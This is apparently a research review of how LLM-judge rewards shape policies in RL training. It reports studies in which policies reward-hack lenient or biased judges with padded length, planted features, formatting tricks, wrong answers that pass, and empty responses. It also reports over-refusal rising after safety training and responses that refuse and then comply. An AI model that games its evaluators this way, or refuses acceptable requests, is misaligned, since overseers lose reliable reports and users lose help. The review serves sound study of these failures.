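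### Does a longer scale help?

Three other training studies compared coarse and fine scores, and their results seem to disagree. They used the scales for different purposes.

In an appendix, Garg and colleagues compared a 4-point scale with one from 0 to 10. On new coding tasks, average accuracy over 16 attempts was 56% with the shorter scale and 37% with the longer one, but the share of tasks that the policy got right at least once fell from 85% to 83%. The shorter scale made the policy more consistent without increasing the number of tasks it could do. On math, which the policy hadn't trained on, average accuracy rose from 50% to 53%.

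The policy in this study was learning to be a judge. It rated two solutions, one right and one wrong, and its reward depended on how far apart the ratings were and whether the right solution had the higher one. The scale was therefore part of the policy's answer, and the reward relied on already knowing which solution was right. The researchers think the longer scale allowed many small partial credits, which weakened the training signal. The result is weak evidence about whether a judge should grade a policy's responses out of 4 or out of 10.

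In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that training on ratings from a longer scale reduced toxicity more. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses for toxicity and other qualities on a 5-point scale. They then trained seven open models on the toxicity ratings with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity fell by 0.242 with 5-point ratings, 0.225 with 3-point ratings and 0.198 with 2-point ratings.

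All the raters in that study used a 5-point scale. The researchers then made the 3-point ratings by merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", and for the 2-point version they also dropped the neutral ratings. If the five ratings were equally common, two responses picked at random would have different ratings 80% of the time on the original scale and 64% of the time on the 3-point scale. On the 2-point scale, only 32% of the original pairs would still have two different ratings. The loss in performance was modest considering how much data this could remove. The raters were people, who may use the middle and ends of a scale differently from a language model judge.

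A reward can fail to distinguish between responses even when the judge marks many separate criteria. If only a response that meets every criterion earns a reward, and each of 18 criteria has an independent 80% chance of being met, fewer than 2% of responses will earn anything. If responses are sampled in groups of six, 90% of the groups will contain no rewarded response. With a 90% chance per criterion, 38% of groups would still have none.

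Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) set out to avoid this problem in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-14B on questions about heart disease using GRPO with groups of six responses, and a judge marked each criterion as met or not met. They designed two rewards that give partial credit, one of which adds a bonus for long checklists. The policies trained on these rewards reached accuracies of 0.502 and 0.498 on 500 held-out questions, up from 0.362 before training. A policy trained on a single overall rating from the judge reached 0.412.

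Another run in the same experiment is evidence against crediting the improvement to finer scores. It trained a policy on a weighted sum of the same kind of yes-or-no verdicts, with fixed weights for essential, important and optional criteria. A weighted sum gives partial credit and can take many values, yet that policy reached only 0.396, no better than with the single rating. The bonus for long checklists can't be a simple explanation either. A bonus that multiplied every reward in a group by the same number would cancel out, so it can matter only if it widens some gaps within a group more than others, for example by favoring nearly perfect responses. The way the verdicts were turned into a reward clearly mattered, but the experiment doesn't isolate which feature made the difference.

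A clinician later reviewed the best policy's answers to 56 questions and considered 61% of them acceptable. The review covered only that policy, so it doesn't show whether patients would notice the difference between the rewards.

A single overall score isn't always saturated. Zhang and colleagues also had judges pick the best of several complete responses by scoring each from 0 to 100 against the question's full checklist. When responses tied for the top score, the system chose the one it had generated first. If a judge had given everything the top score, the system would always have chosen the first response, and generating more would not have helped. But the average gain over a single response grew from 7.8 points with four responses to 17.2 with 40. With a detailed checklist and 101 possible scores, these judges could evidently tell the responses apart.

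Together, the studies support keeping the real distinctions a rater makes, but they don't show that asking for a longer scale creates them. In the one direct comparison of scale lengths with language model judges, the longer scale helped the stronger judge but had no reliable effect on the weaker one.

### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

A developer can also get finer scores without changing the scale. Instead of the printed score, the reward can be the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities for them:

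$$\bar s = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

The sum runs over the points of the scale, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the judge's probability of giving score *k*, rescaled so that the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1.

Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two responses:

| | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Printed score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |
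| Response B | 5% | 60% | 35% | 4 | 4.3 |

If a group contains these two responses and two others that each have a printed score of 4 and an average of 4.0, the advantages computed from the printed scores are all zero. Computed from the averages, they are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

The same method can separate responses at the top of the scale. Suppose a judge gives a score of 10 a probability of 95% for one response and 70% for another. It will print a 10 for both, but if the rest of the probability is on 9, the averages are 9.95 and 9.70. The 573 perfect scores from the prompted judge in the planning study may have hidden such differences. Training on its average scores would have tested this with little extra effort.

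Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a judge ranks responses better when its scores come from its probabilities rather than its printed answers, as did Fan and colleagues. These results don't measure how good a policy the judge trains.

The planning study comes closer to a training test. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained has a separate output for each of five criteria, such as the coherence of the steps, and each output assigns probabilities to five labels from 0 to 4. Half of its score is an average over these probabilities:

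$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j \sum_{c=0}^{4} p_{jc}\,\frac{c}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *p<sub>jc</sub>* is the probability of label *c* on that criterion. If the model gives a plan a 60% chance of a 4, a 30% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 2 on one criterion, that criterion contributes 0.875 times its weight. If the model printed only the most likely label, the criterion would contribute its full weight.

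The other half, *t*, is an overall score that the model produces without going through labels. An extra output layer computes it from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model calculates while reading the plan. Because this score doesn't have to pass through a printed number, the model's habits with printed numbers affect it less. Möller and Ostermann found that some open models judge quality with the same internal components across tasks, which also suggests that there is a common signal to read. But the output layer needs training examples with known scores, and it learns any bias in them.

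On 299 held-out math problems, the reward model scored sound reasoning above a flawed version in 99.2% of pairs, with average scores of 0.93 and 0.27. For small arithmetic slips, the rate was 97.8%. These figures probably overstate its ability to judge real plans, because the errors were planted and of the same types as in its training data. The training comparison also used code rather than math. The team didn't train a policy on the most likely labels or on either half of the score alone, so we can't tell how much the averaging or the direct score contributed to the better coding results.

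### When the extra decimals don't help

Computing the average requires the judge's probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer. A developer can instead run the judge several times with some randomness and average the printed scores, but this costs more. In the example above, a single random score has a standard deviation of 0.56, so each response would need about seven scores for the gap of 0.6 to be twice its standard error. A group of eight responses would take 56 calls.

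Judges may also be overconfident. A judge that is 99.9% sure of a 4 every time will produce averages between 3.999 and 4.001. Overconfidence is particularly likely if the judge first writes a critique that ends with a clear conclusion. The probabilities then show how sure the judge is of the score given that critique, not how sure it is about the response. If a second critique might have come out differently, averaging the scores from several critiques would capture that uncertainty, but the probabilities from one critique would not.

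The most serious risk is that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise, as it does with a stray extra point. With averages of 4.01, 4.01, 4.01 and 4.02, the last response gets an advantage of 1.73. If the difference of 0.01 comes from an irrelevant choice of words, the policy learns to make that choice. With printed scores, all four responses would have received a 4, and the noise would not have affected training.

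Averaging can also disable a common safeguard. Garg and colleagues, like many developers, discard groups in which every reward is the same. Average scores are almost never exactly equal, so this filter would keep nearly every group, and the tie rate would fall to about zero even if the judge were no better at telling responses apart. A developer who uses averages therefore needs to require a minimum spread instead. One way to set it is to score the same responses again with a slightly reworded prompt and measure how much the averages move. Groups whose scores differ by less than that are effectively tied.

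## What habits do models learn from biased judges?

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judge matters by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, separately under five judges with the same questions and rubrics. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge read the rubric for a response and then gave the response one overall rating.

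The medical policies then answered 3,931 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The untrained model scored 0.257. After training, scores ranged from 0.296 with Gemini as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini. That 0.043 spread is slightly more than the smallest gain from training (0.039) and about half the largest (0.082).

GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which may have favored the policy it had trained. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the answers, that policy fell to 0.308 and the one trained by DeepSeek scored highest, at 0.332. The regrade covered policies trained by four judges, and the best still scored 0.047 above the worst.

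The clearest habit the policies learned was writing long answers. The table compares the main test with one that used 1,000 of the questions and cut answers off at about 4,000 characters. The main test allowed about eight times as much.

| Judge in training | Average length in characters | Answers that reached 4,000 characters | Score, short limit | Score, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1,610 | 4% | 0.266 | 0.257 |
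| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16% | 0.310 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 43% | 0.296 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76% | 0.317 | 0.338 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97% | 0.208 | 0.322 |

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, nearly every answer reached the length limit, and the cut-off answers scored worse than the untrained model's. When its answers could finish, the same policy clearly outperformed the untrained model. But the extra length wasn't necessary. When the team added a length penalty to the reward from GPT-4o-mini, the answers averaged 1,815 characters and the score with the short limit rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

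The judges also seem to have affected how well the policies handled uncertainty. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the score rose by 0.078 on questions with a clear answer but by only 0.002 on questions whose uncertainty no further information could resolve. With GPT-4o-mini, the gains were 0.081 and 0.094. Each group has only about 200 questions, and the score measures how well an answer handled the uncertainty, not how much it hedged. All five policies' scores on emergencies fell, by 0.011 to 0.063, even though their overall scores rose.

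These judges differ in accuracy, content preferences and response style all at once, so the experiment can't show which difference caused a habit.

### Why averaging two judges didn't help

Liu and colleagues next trained policies on the ratings of two judges. The policy trained on a plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 scored by the policies trained on each judge alone.

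Averaging judges' scores keeps part of each judge's error. In one example, an ethics question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to be no, but the policy answered that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this response 4.99 out of 5, and a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96, for an average of about 3.5. If the other responses in its group average 3, this response still gets a positive advantage despite contradicting the rubric.

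In the runs with that pair of judges, the ratings were far apart for about 25% of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. The ratings were closer together for the rest, so GPT-4o-mini was more generous to some responses than to others, and its leniency didn't cancel out as it would have if it were uniform.

The team's remedy has two parts. The first gives more weight to the more confident judge. Each judge's rating becomes an average over its probabilities for the five scores, and its weight depends on how spread out those probabilities are:

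$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1 + c_2E_2}{c_1+c_2}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+v_j}$$

*E<sub>j</sub>* is judge *j*'s average rating and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the variance of its probabilities. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, so its weight is 1. The other is split evenly between a 2 and a 4, so its average is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 1.5)/1.5, or about 3.67, instead of the unweighted average of 3.5.

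Weighting alone didn't help. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, it produced a score of 0.330, slightly below the score with either judge by itself. A lenient judge can be very confident, since an average of 4.99 means nearly all the probability is on a 5.

The second part ignores a response if the judges' ratings differ by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale. The response gets the average reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage is zero. With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, this raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. The policy trained with both weighting and dropping disputed responses, using DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, scored 0.364, the highest in the study. It also ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading.

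It isn't clear how reliable these gains are. On the 1,000-question test, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 when the team dropped nothing, 0.273 when it dropped 2% of the responses, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% should lower the score so much when dropping 5% raises it. Some of this is probably chance variation between training runs, which could also explain part of the spread between the five judges. On science questions, where the team repeated the training five times, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

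Dropping also has a drawback when the stricter judge is right. The policy doesn't learn to repeat the bad response, but it doesn't learn to avoid it either.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge and watched the policy learn to exploit it, so that they could trace the resulting habit to that bias. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task better. Their system, CHERRL, uses two Qwen3.5-27B judges. One scores the response against its rubric, and the other checks for a single irrelevant feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it is present.

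The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a particular layout. The bonus is part of *b* in the formula *s* = *f*(*q* + *b*). CHERRL therefore injects content preferences rather than response styles, so its results can't show what a policy learns from leniency or central tendency.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with one bias per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature that the bias rewarded, and its reward kept rising while the rubric score without the bonus leveled off or fell. In the other two runs, it did not learn to add blessings in instruction following or to use the special layout in health answers, perhaps because it rarely produced them there at the start.

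| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. If 20% of bad responses contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 12% of good ones did.

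On both tasks, the policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature was already more common in good responses. If a good response contains a favored word, GRPO makes that word more likely along with the rest of the response, and the policy then receives the bonus more often. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, so the rubric score initially discouraged it. This explanation is tentative because there were only six runs, and how rare each feature was at the start may also have mattered.

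Once the policy had found a feature, the share of responses containing it usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

The three biased policies scored lower on two benchmarks than the policy trained without a bonus. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, they scored 23.7 to 27.3, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a bonus and 31.7 for the untrained model. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policies that learned favored words or blessings improved only slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, while the self-praising policy fell to 36.1.

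A general benchmark could fail to show the damage. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this model shares some of the preferences the policies had learned.

### Rising scores and falling quality

A policy can also exploit leniency that researchers did not plant in the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer met each criterion of a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. GPT-4o-mini's grades served as the proxy score and Sonnet's as the gold score.

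On medical questions, the largest policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. When GPT-4o-mini erred, it was almost always too lenient. Late in training, it passed about 40% of the criteria when Claude did not, and it never rejected more than 3.1% that Claude passed.

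One score rose while the other fell, so the errors must have changed as the policy changed. If GPT-4o-mini had added the same amount to every score, the two scores would have risen and fallen together. The errors could in principle be Claude's, but the answers suggest they are GPT-4o-mini's. The policy had learned to make its answers look organized. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran until it reached the length limit.

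By then, GPT-4o-mini was giving the medical policy 98% of the available reward on its training questions. With so few failed criteria left, small differences in formatting may have determined which responses had a positive advantage.

As a remedy, the team leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every response in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. Leaving out half of the criteria raised the largest policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The peak score changed little, and the science score still fell by 16.4 points afterward, so the method slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The gains were larger when the team also dropped criteria with similar wording together, so that a trick wasn't still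 rewarded through a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion.

Weaker judges can produce the same pattern. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge all eventually received very high rewards from it. Their gold scores fell very low when the judge scored without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, the gold scores peaked higher and declined less, but still declined.

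### Wrong answers that pass

Math problems have known answers, so researchers can measure during training how often a judge accepts wrong answers, without needing a second judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. The model then trained on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected.

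After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, while its acceptance rate for correct answers stayed at about 96%. The difference between these two rates therefore fell from 0.31 to 0.06. A policy stops learning to answer correctly when this difference reaches zero.

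False acceptance rose because the wrong answers became harder to reject. It still rose from 65% to 89% when Zhou used a fixed copy of the original judge on a subset of the problems. The wrong answers were shorter and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the known solution, the judge's pass rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the rise in false acceptance.

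The wrong answers also misled models that had played no part in the training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 57% of the wrong answers produced before training and 77% of those produced after. Requiring three models from different companies to agree still let through 55% in one run and 65% on average.

These figures come from a setting that made the problem worse. Zhou had the policy answer in a short format without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the share of answers that pass and the share that are right can't exceed the share that are wrong, so greater accuracy lowers the maximum gap. When the policy could reason and got 76% to 88% right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. With Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs.

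Telling the judge to recompute the answer left its false acceptance rate at 72%, but making it write down its own answer before considering the policy's answer reduced the rate to about 1%. The judge had been able to solve the problems even when it accepted wrong answers. This remedy works only when the task has a definite answer that the judge can find.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found much the same with GRPO and separate, fixed judges. The study paired two small policies with eight judges in 12 combinations. The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations with acceptance records, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The wrong answers that passed were typically fluent solutions with a faulty setup or an arithmetic error.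 In one problem, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

When rewards were based on the correct answers instead of the judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge had caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy still showed no detectable improvement.

### Predicting which errors a policy will learn

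A developer might get some warning of the problem before training by testing how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. In Wang's experiment, the judges that did this better at the start ended up accepting fewer of the new wrong answers (a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations). For this comparison, Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it initially accepted 80% of the right answers. This made the judges about equally strict, so the result concerns their accuracy rather than their leniency. But even the best judge's false acceptance rate rose from 16% to 47% with one policy and from 22% to 54% with the other.

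Wang also used the first eight combinations to choose a more complex predictor, and committed to it before testing three new judges. It put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, while simple accuracy got all three right. A random ordering would get all three right one time in six, so the test is weak evidence.

A judge may also accept responses that contain no solution at all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of 14 known kinds of empty response a policy would learn first. Their prediction multiplies two rates measured before training:

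$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

A kind of response earns about *Npf* rewards per training step, where *N* is the number of responses per step, which was 256, *p* is the share of the policy's responses that are of that kind, and *f* is the share of those that the judge accepts. If the policy produces one kind 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of them, that kind earns about 6 rewards per step. If the policy produces another kind 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of them, that kind earns about 2. The policy should learn the first kind sooner, although the judge is more lenient toward the second.

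The policy learned to give an empty response in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The kind of empty response it learned first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-acceptance rate in only six. Lyu and colleagues did six more runs with pairs of responses chosen so that predictions based on exposure and on one of the two rates would be opposite. The prediction based on exposure was correct every time.

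The policies learned these responses only on hard problems. On these, the exploitable judges initially accepted about 20% of all responses, so a falsely accepted response stood out from its group and had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems. Whether the same leniency does harm can therefore depend on the prompts.

The policy in this study had only 1.5 billion parameters and produced almost none of the empty responses on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first had to add them to its earlier training data. Exposure also predicts only which kind of response takes over first. In several runs, another kind that the judge accepted more often took over later.

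The two studies seem to disagree about judge accuracy, which predicted the outcome for Wang but not for Lyu and colleagues. The policies in Wang's study learned ordinary-looking wrong solutions, which are common in an accuracy test. The empty responses in Lyu and colleagues' study were so rare in such a test that a judge could accept most of them and still score very well. A judge's average leniency is of little use for predicting either outcome. A developer needs to know how often the judge accepts the kinds of wrong responses that the policy is likely to write.

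### The same opinions with coarser scores

Safety training provides the closest thing to an experiment on response style. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) used Jev, a commercial typed decision model, to estimate the probability that a response is harmful. For harmful requests, one version of the reward was 1 minus this probability, and another was 1 if the probability was below 50% and 0 otherwise. Jev's estimate for a given response is the same in both versions, so they differ only in *f*, the step that turns the estimate into a score.

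In a test with human labels, all of Jev's confident errors were lenient. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. The researchers tracked how often Jev confidently passed harmful responses during training, using another model, Qwen3Guard, to identify them.

After training on the probabilities, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful responses that Jev confidently passed. In the main run, their share of all responses to harmful requests fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. With the pass-or-fail reward, that share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. One likely reason is that a response with a 45% chance of being harmful gets the full pass-or-fail reward, while the probability reward still favors a safer one. The pass-or-fail reward also gave all eight responses the same score in 92% of groups, compared with 70% to 75% for the probability reward.

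People who checked a sample from the probability runs considered only 13% of the suspected misses harmful, so Qwen3Guard probably overstated the problem. Nobody checked the pass-or-fail runs this way.

The policies' refusal rates show that the judge alone doesn't determine which habits a policy learns. Before training, Llama refused 29% of a set of requests that sound harmful but are acceptable. After training on the probabilities, it refused 26% in one run and 16% in another. With the same kind of reward, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in another.

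The probability reward also made both models less helpful. A language model preferred the trained Llama's answers to the original model's only 23% and 34% of the time. Adding a helpfulness score for ordinary requests raised these rates to 59% and 53%, and the answers were still shorter than the original model's. Judges can therefore reward improvements without making answers longer.

One run that used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the judge showed a significant rise in responses that WildGuard confidently passed but a second grader considered harmful. Most of these responses began by refusing and then provided what the user had asked for.

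### Tone, hedging and candor

Predictions about how a judge's leniency or central tendency affects a policy's tone, hedging or candor are inferences from how the training works. None of these experiments changes only either bias and then measures these habits, and there may be no such experiment yet. Zhang and colleagues changed how judges gave their scores, but they compared the resulting policies by rubric grades.

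Uniform leniency should not directly affect tone under GRPO, because it cancels out within a group unless scores reach the top of the scale. Central tendency should matter mainly when it creates ties or lets one criterion outweigh another. For example, if a judge gave nearly every answer a 4 for candor, training would depend on other criteria, such as polish. The policy would then become less candid if its most polished answers also left out doubts.

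Uneven leniency could affect hedging directly. In an invented example, a policy is unsure of an answer and would be right 60% of the time if it committed to one. The judge passes 95% of confident right answers, 75% of confident wrong answers and 80% of answers that admit doubt. Confident answers then pass 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87% of the time, so training favors confidence. If the judge passed only 30% of confident wrong answers, confident answers would pass 69% of the time and training would favor admitting doubt. The two kinds of answer pass equally often when the judge passes 57.5% of confident wrong answers, and many of the judges in these studies passed more than that by the end of training.

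The closest evidence on candor comes from the science questions that Yang and colleagues used, where some grading criteria require an answer to state the limitations of a method or finding. At the end of training, Claude judged that the policy trained on the full rubric met 52% of these criteria, while the policy trained with half of the criteria left out at each step met 65%. This suggests that the first policy mentioned limitations less often because it had learned easier ways to satisfy a lenient judge. But each policy was trained only once, and stating a method's limitations is different from admitting one's own uncertainty.

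## Do clearer labels, examples and reference answers help judges use the scale?

Researchers who study human raters have tools for changing how people use a scale, and a developer could copy at least three of them in a judge's prompt. Researchers describe each point on the scale as observable behavior, train raters on shared examples, and have every rater score the same fixed cases to compare how they use the scale.

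### What worked on people

Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced *behaviorally anchored rating scales* in 1963. ("Anchor" here means a scale label, not the anchoring effect.) Head nurses supplied examples of good and bad nursing. Other nurses then sorted the examples by the quality each one illustrated, and Smith and Kendall dropped those the nurses disagreed on. The remaining examples became the scale labels. The labels were clearer, but reviews by Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis in 1975 and by Landy and Farr in 1980 found no consistent advantage over simpler scales.

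Training has a better record, depending on what it teaches. Warning raters about leniency and halo makes their ratings look less lenient, but Bernardin and Pence found in 1980 that it also made the ratings less accurate. The raters had apparently replaced one habit with another. Similarly, a "strict grader" preamble made ten language models worse at marking an exam. In *frame-of-reference training*, people rate sample performances, then learn what ratings experts gave and why. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Woehr and Huffcutt found that it improved accuracy more than other kinds of training.

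Gary King and colleagues proposed *anchoring vignettes* in 2004. Survey respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people described in short passages. In one of their surveys, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for the vignette ratings. The method assumes that everyone understands a vignette the same way, and that people rate themselves and the vignettes by the same standard. Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in 2011 on health data from England and found evidence against each, so the correction isn't always reliable.

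### Rewriting "average warmth"

Suppose a judge has to rate the warmth of replies from 1 to 5. A user writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time, feel stupid, and want to know how to book another.

| Score | Vague label | Behavioral label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very cold | Blames or belittles the user |
| 2 | Cold | Answers the question but ignores what the user said about their feelings |
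| 3 | Average warmth | Acknowledges the feelings in words that would fit almost any message, such as "I'm sorry to hear that" |
| 4 | Warm | Responds to a detail the user gave, such as this being the third attempt |
| 5 | Very warm | Responds to a detail and adapts the advice to it, for example by suggesting a lesson on whatever went wrong last time |

The vague label for a 3 requires a judge to estimate how warm a typical reply is, and two judges may estimate this differently. The behavioral label doesn't require that estimate, so the new labels should reduce differences in severity between judges and between versions of the same judge. They may also make low scores easier to give, because the judge only has to identify that a reply ignored the user's feelings.

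Clearer labels wouldn't stop a judge from favoring long replies, which have more room to mention one of the user's details. They also wouldn't keep scores from saturating once nearly every reply earns a 4 or a 5. And the policy could learn to repeat a detail in every reply, which satisfies the label for a 4 without being especially warm.

Behavioral labels are also hard to write. The developers of the Salamandra language models described every point on their judges' scales so the judges would know what each score meant. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), dividing some criteria into five levels made the differences so fine that even experts had trouble scoring accurately. The developers switched to yes-or-no scores for some of those criteria.

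### Tests of labels on judges

Krosnick's advice to label every point may matter less for language models. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B score responses from 1 to 5, giving them descriptions of either all five scores or only the 1 and the 5. The correlation with human scores was about the same, though slightly higher when only the 1 and the 5 were described.

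Removing the criteria altogether lowered GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores more, from 0.67 to 0.59, and the correlation fell to 0.49 when the researchers also removed the reference answer. GPT-4o's repeated scores for the same response remained about as consistent as before, so a developer who checked only consistency would have missed the drop. These are correlations, so they can't show whether describing the middle of the scale changes leniency or crowding.

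More specific labels didn't help in a small test reported in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026). Two models rated 69 short survey answers, using either generic labels or labels written for the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the expected rating 87% of the time with both kinds. GPT-4o did so 83% of the time with generic labels and 80% with specific ones, a difference of two answers. In the same study, behavioral labels raised accuracy from 53% to 82% on 17 answers. But that test scored each answer by how similar its text was to each label's text, rather than using a language model as a judge. Formal labels such as "very satisfied" and "somewhat satisfied" are too alike for that method, but a language model can already distinguish them.

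A label can still help by showing which end of the scale is which. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) had models predict how individual Europeans had answered survey questions. Naming both ends of the scale in words, instead of giving only the numbers, raised the median correlation with the real answers from 0.010 to 0.079. The labels' effect was particularly clear on items numbered in the opposite direction from the others, which suggests the models had been reading some scales backward. The correlation was tiny even with the labels, and answering as someone else is a different task from grading.

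Clearer wording can also make judges agree with one another without making them agree with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges from three companies apply each part of a rubric to sample responses. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, then rewrote the parts the judges disagreed on most, and the researchers added example verdicts where they could.

On news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts of the rubric raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Rewriting the same number of other parts left it at 0.572, so the gain depended on which parts were rewritten. But the judges' rank correlation with human experts was 0.501 with the original rubric, 0.494 with the disputed parts rewritten, and 0.516 with the other parts rewritten. None of these differences was clearly more than chance. On medical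 answers and dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the amount the researchers had set in advance.

This is probably because disagreement among judges shows where a rubric is ambiguous but not which reading the human raters had in mind. If "warm" could mean polite or personal, rewriting the rubric can lead every judge to interpret it as polite when the human raters meant personal. A developer needs at least a few human ratings, or the human raters' original instructions, to choose between the two readings.

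Judges sometimes make errors even when they understand the rubric. One criterion in Han and Kim's medical set is met only if the response doesn't ask the user for more information. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a test response that only asked for more information, it correctly explained that the response broke the rule, then marked the criterion as met. A clearer description of the behavior probably wouldn't prevent this error, but stating the criterion positively might.

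### Scored examples

Examples are the closest thing in a prompt to frame-of-reference training. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added three scored essays to the prompt, one good, one middling and one weak, along with some context about the assignment. The judges scored 13 combinations of essay task and criterion, each in a separate call. GPT-4o's rank agreement with human scores improved significantly on all 13. For word choice on one task, it rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama-3.1-70B improved significantly on only two and got significantly worse on three.

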